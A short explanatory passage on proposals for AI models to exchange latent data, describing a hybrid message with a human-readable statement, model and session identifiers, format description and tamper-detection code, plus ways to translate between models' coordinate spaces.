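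Liu proposes a hybrid message that would include this information. It would contain a short readable statement for people to check, the latent data, the identity of the model, the session, a description of the data's format and a code for detecting alterations. A cryptographic link would prevent anyone from replacing one part without the others. If the latent data were missing or malformed, the receiver would use text instead.

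Such a message would identify the sender's coordinates, but the receiver would still need the same base model or a translator to use it. Bagheri's published interface would also fix the coordinates, but only for models trained to fit it. For existing products, the closest substitute is to name a public checkpoint in the message and have each developer translate to and from that checkpoint's coordinates.
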